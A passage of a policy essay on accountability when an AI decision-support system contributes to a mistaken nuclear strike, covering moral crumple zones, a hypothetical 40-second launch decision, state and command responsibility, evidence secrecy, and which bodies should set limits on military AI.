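A signed promise to take the blame partly meets Sparrow's worry about fairness, because the person would have taken the risk knowingly. It would also be useful because a general's refusal to sign would be a warning about the system. But volunteering to take the blame does not show that somebody deserves it, and a volunteer could shield the people who made the worst decisions.

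The replies show that somebody can usually fairly answer for a machine's mistake, though that person may not be the one who is blamed.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if she had little control over the system. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

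One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level the operators needed to know, and managers had ignored problems with the filters for weeks.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, which came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 20 seconds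 after the sensors froze.

Elish points out that regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so any failure after that counts as the pilot's. A defence ministry could do the same by certifying a warning system that gives an officer 40 seconds to approve or reject a strike, without testing whether anyone can judge a strike in that time.

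Elish does not claim that operators always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame went mainly to its manufacturer. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had months to find it before the press reported the story. Elish chose her cases to explain the idea, so they cannot show how common the pattern is, and they concern public blame in the United States more than legal liability.

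### Forty seconds and a town

Suppose a country with few nuclear weapons fears losing them in a first strike. Its head of state has authorised a duty officer to launch one nuclear missile at an enemy base if that base fires a nuclear-armed glider. A glider appears on radar four minutes before impact. An AI system estimates a 92% chance that the glider's warhead is nuclear and recommends the strike. Tracking the glider and preparing the missile take up most of the four minutes, leaving the officer 40 seconds to decide. She approves the strike.

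The glider is conventional and kills ten people at an airfield. The nuclear missile destroys the launch base and kills 20,000 people in the town next to it.

**The officer** helped cause those deaths. Article 57 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and to refrain if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. In 40 seconds, she could feasibly do little more than look for contradictory data and ask one question.

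The AI system was wrong about the warhead, but its output did not conceal the danger to the town. The base was a military target, and 20,000 civilians would have died even if the glider had been nuclear. A court might therefore excuse the officer for believing the system's assessment of the warhead and still ask why she carried out a plan that would destroy a town.

Whether these rules cover nuclear weapons is partly disputed. The United States never ratified the 1977 agreement and, like Britain and France, maintains that the agreement's new rules do not apply to nuclear weapons. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the law of war in general does apply to them, but it could not decide whether using them would be unlawful if a state's survival were at stake.

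**Commanders** are criminally liable under the doctrine of command responsibility if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine may not apply to a delegated response, because an officer who made an honest mistake may not have committed a crime and a machine cannot commit one. A commander would more probably answer for her own decisions, for example if she helped to plan the strike or ignored exercises in which officers approved every false alarm.

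**The head of state** bears most of the moral and political responsibility. He approved the target, gave an officer the authority to destroy it, and insisted on launching before impact, and he made all these decisions when no missile was on its way. He could reply that a country with few weapons cannot risk waiting. That fear is reasonable in a large attack, but a single glider was unlikely to destroy the whole force.

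Foreign courts generally cannot try a serving head of state. The International Criminal Court does not recognise this immunity, but only two of the nine nuclear-armed states, Britain and France, are members.

**The procurement office** should have asked what the system could reliably determine. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) advises commanders to check a decision-support system's scope, whether its training data support its conclusions, and how well its users understand it. It recommends extra scrutiny of predictions unless they rest on well-understood physical laws and relevant data, as a calculation of where a ballistic missile will land does. An estimate of what is inside a glider's warhead rests on neither, so it needs that extra scrutiny.

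States that joined the 1977 agreement must also review whether new weapons would be lawful to use. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to require such reviews for decision-support software too. Officials who bought a bad system would probably face auditors and legislators rather than a criminal court.

**The developer** is in a much better position if it warned the buyer that nobody had validated the warhead estimate. If it hid the problem or exaggerated its test results, it deserves a large share of the blame, though it might still escape liability. Relatives of passengers on Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that had helped build Aegis, but in 1992 an American appeals court dismissed the case because US law bars such claims over wartime combat.

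The state answers for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. Nobody has to prove that a particular officer was to blame. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2023) therefore argues that military AI may complicate individual responsibility but poses no special problem for state responsibility.

Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) argues that opaque algorithms make it extremely difficult to prove that a state directed a violation. But the legal test it discusses comes from a case about a foreign government's support for rebels, and that test does not apply to a state's own officer using its army's software.

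The state in the example would probably claim self-defence, since the glider attack was real, but its response would still have to be necessary and proportionate. In a 2003 case about US attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the International Court of Justice treated necessity as a strict and objective test, so an honest belief in the 92% figure might not be enough. If the strike was unlawful, the state would owe reparation.

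A state's responsibility could also begin before a system is in use. Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* examines failures at this stage. They include failing to ensure during development or purchase that the system complies with international law, according to a summary by the Asser Institute, the Dutch research centre where she works.

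The attacking state is responsible for launching the glider. It also made the mistake more likely by choosing a missile that could carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, although this would not excuse the nuclear strike.

### If the officer or the machine had acted differently

The deaths are the same in each version below, but the blame is not:

| What happened | The officer | Those who chose the system and its rules |
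|---|---|---|
| The system correctly reported a conventional glider and advised waiting, but the officer launched | Most of the blame, unless she had good reason to doubt the report | Some, for letting one person launch |
| The system wrongly reported a nuclear glider, and the officer approved the strike | Little for believing the report, if she could not check it | Most of the blame |
| The system wrongly reported a nuclear glider and launched by itself | None, if she had no part in switching it on | Nearly all the blame |

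The state's responsibility is the same in all three.

Investigators should judge an officer who overrode sound advice from the system by what she could have known at the time. If they punish officers only for overriding the system, they will add to the fear of blame that can already lead officers to follow it.

Removing human approval makes moral responsibility easier to assign in one respect. There is no operator to blame, so responsibility falls on whoever switched on the automatic mode. The Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality* reports wide though not unanimous agreement in UN talks that people must remain responsible for decisions to use force and that machines cannot bear responsibility.

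Criminal law is less well suited to this version. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court usually have to prove intent and knowledge. A leader who knew that the machine might launch by mistake, but hoped it would not, was reckless but may not have committed a war crime. This gap results from how states have defined the crime, and they could close it by making it an offence to field such a machine recklessly.

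### When no court can act

An investigation would need the sensor data, the system's output, the exact version of the software, and a record of what the officer saw and for how long. Much of this would be secret, and the armed forces under investigation would hold it. A routine update could overwrite the software, and an attack could destroy the other records. Governments could reduce these problems by sending copies to a distant site outside the commander's control, although even complete records would not show what the officer was thinking.

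Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the right people were blamed. After India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in 2022, it dismissed three air force officers for not following procedure. They may have deserved it, but the government did not publish the full inquiry. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) warns that victims may have no remedy if nobody can establish who was responsible or how the decision was made.

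Even with good evidence, a court might not be able to hold anyone responsible. The International Court of Justice can rule on a dispute between states only if both accept its jurisdiction, and five nuclear powers can veto action by the UN Security Council. After a large nuclear exchange, there might be no working government to pay compensation and few surviving witnesses. In that case, the prospect of a trial would do little to make leaders careful.

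Some leaders may welcome having a machine to blame. A president who had authorised a disastrous strike could say that the software misled him, and the records needed to disprove this might be secret. Claiming a malfunction might occasionally do good, if it persuaded the other side that the launch was a mistake and stopped it from retaliating. But a government that expected to use this excuse would have less reason to prevent malfunctions.

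Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets or recommend lethal force. This would make it harder to blame the software. But if that person were always the duty officer, the rule would make her take the blame for other people's decisions. The people who approved the system and the 40-second deadline should also have to sign for those decisions.

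### Who should set the limits

If courts may be unable to act afterwards, the rules people set beforehand matter more. Reed argues in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* that new weapons technology creates accountability problems throughout a weapon's life, and calls for a mechanism to assign accountability. A legislature, a defence ministry or a supplier could each claim to be the right body to set the limits.

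A legislature has the best claim to decide which responses a machine may ever carry out. Voters can remove its members, its laws bind later ministers, and it can debate the principle in public. Simpson and Müller think that public authorities have a duty to regulate autonomous weapons and deserve blame if they fail to. But legislators often lack technical knowledge and access to secret plans. If they write a detailed law, it could soon be out of date, but a vague one would leave the real decisions to somebody else.

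A ministry knows the threats, the crews and the other equipment, and it can change a setting the day after a bad exercise. It also bears the consequences if a limit prevents a crew from stopping a missile. But it would be judging its own system. Armed forces have good reasons to value speed, and they may underrate a danger that has not yet harmed anyone.

A supplier may understand best how its model fails, as Anthropic argued in its dispute with the Pentagon, and it can refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. But nobody elected the company, it knows little about military operations, and it may have commercial reasons to be too strict or too lax. Its limits also stop protecting the public if the ministry switches to a less cautious supplier.

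The legislature should decide whether a machine may fire without approval, and at which targets. The ministry should set the technical limits within that law, and an inspector who does not report to the ministry should check the tests. The supplier should have to state in writing what its system has not been shown to do, such as recognise a nuclear warhead. A minister who ignored that statement could not later claim that nobody had foreseen a resulting mistake.
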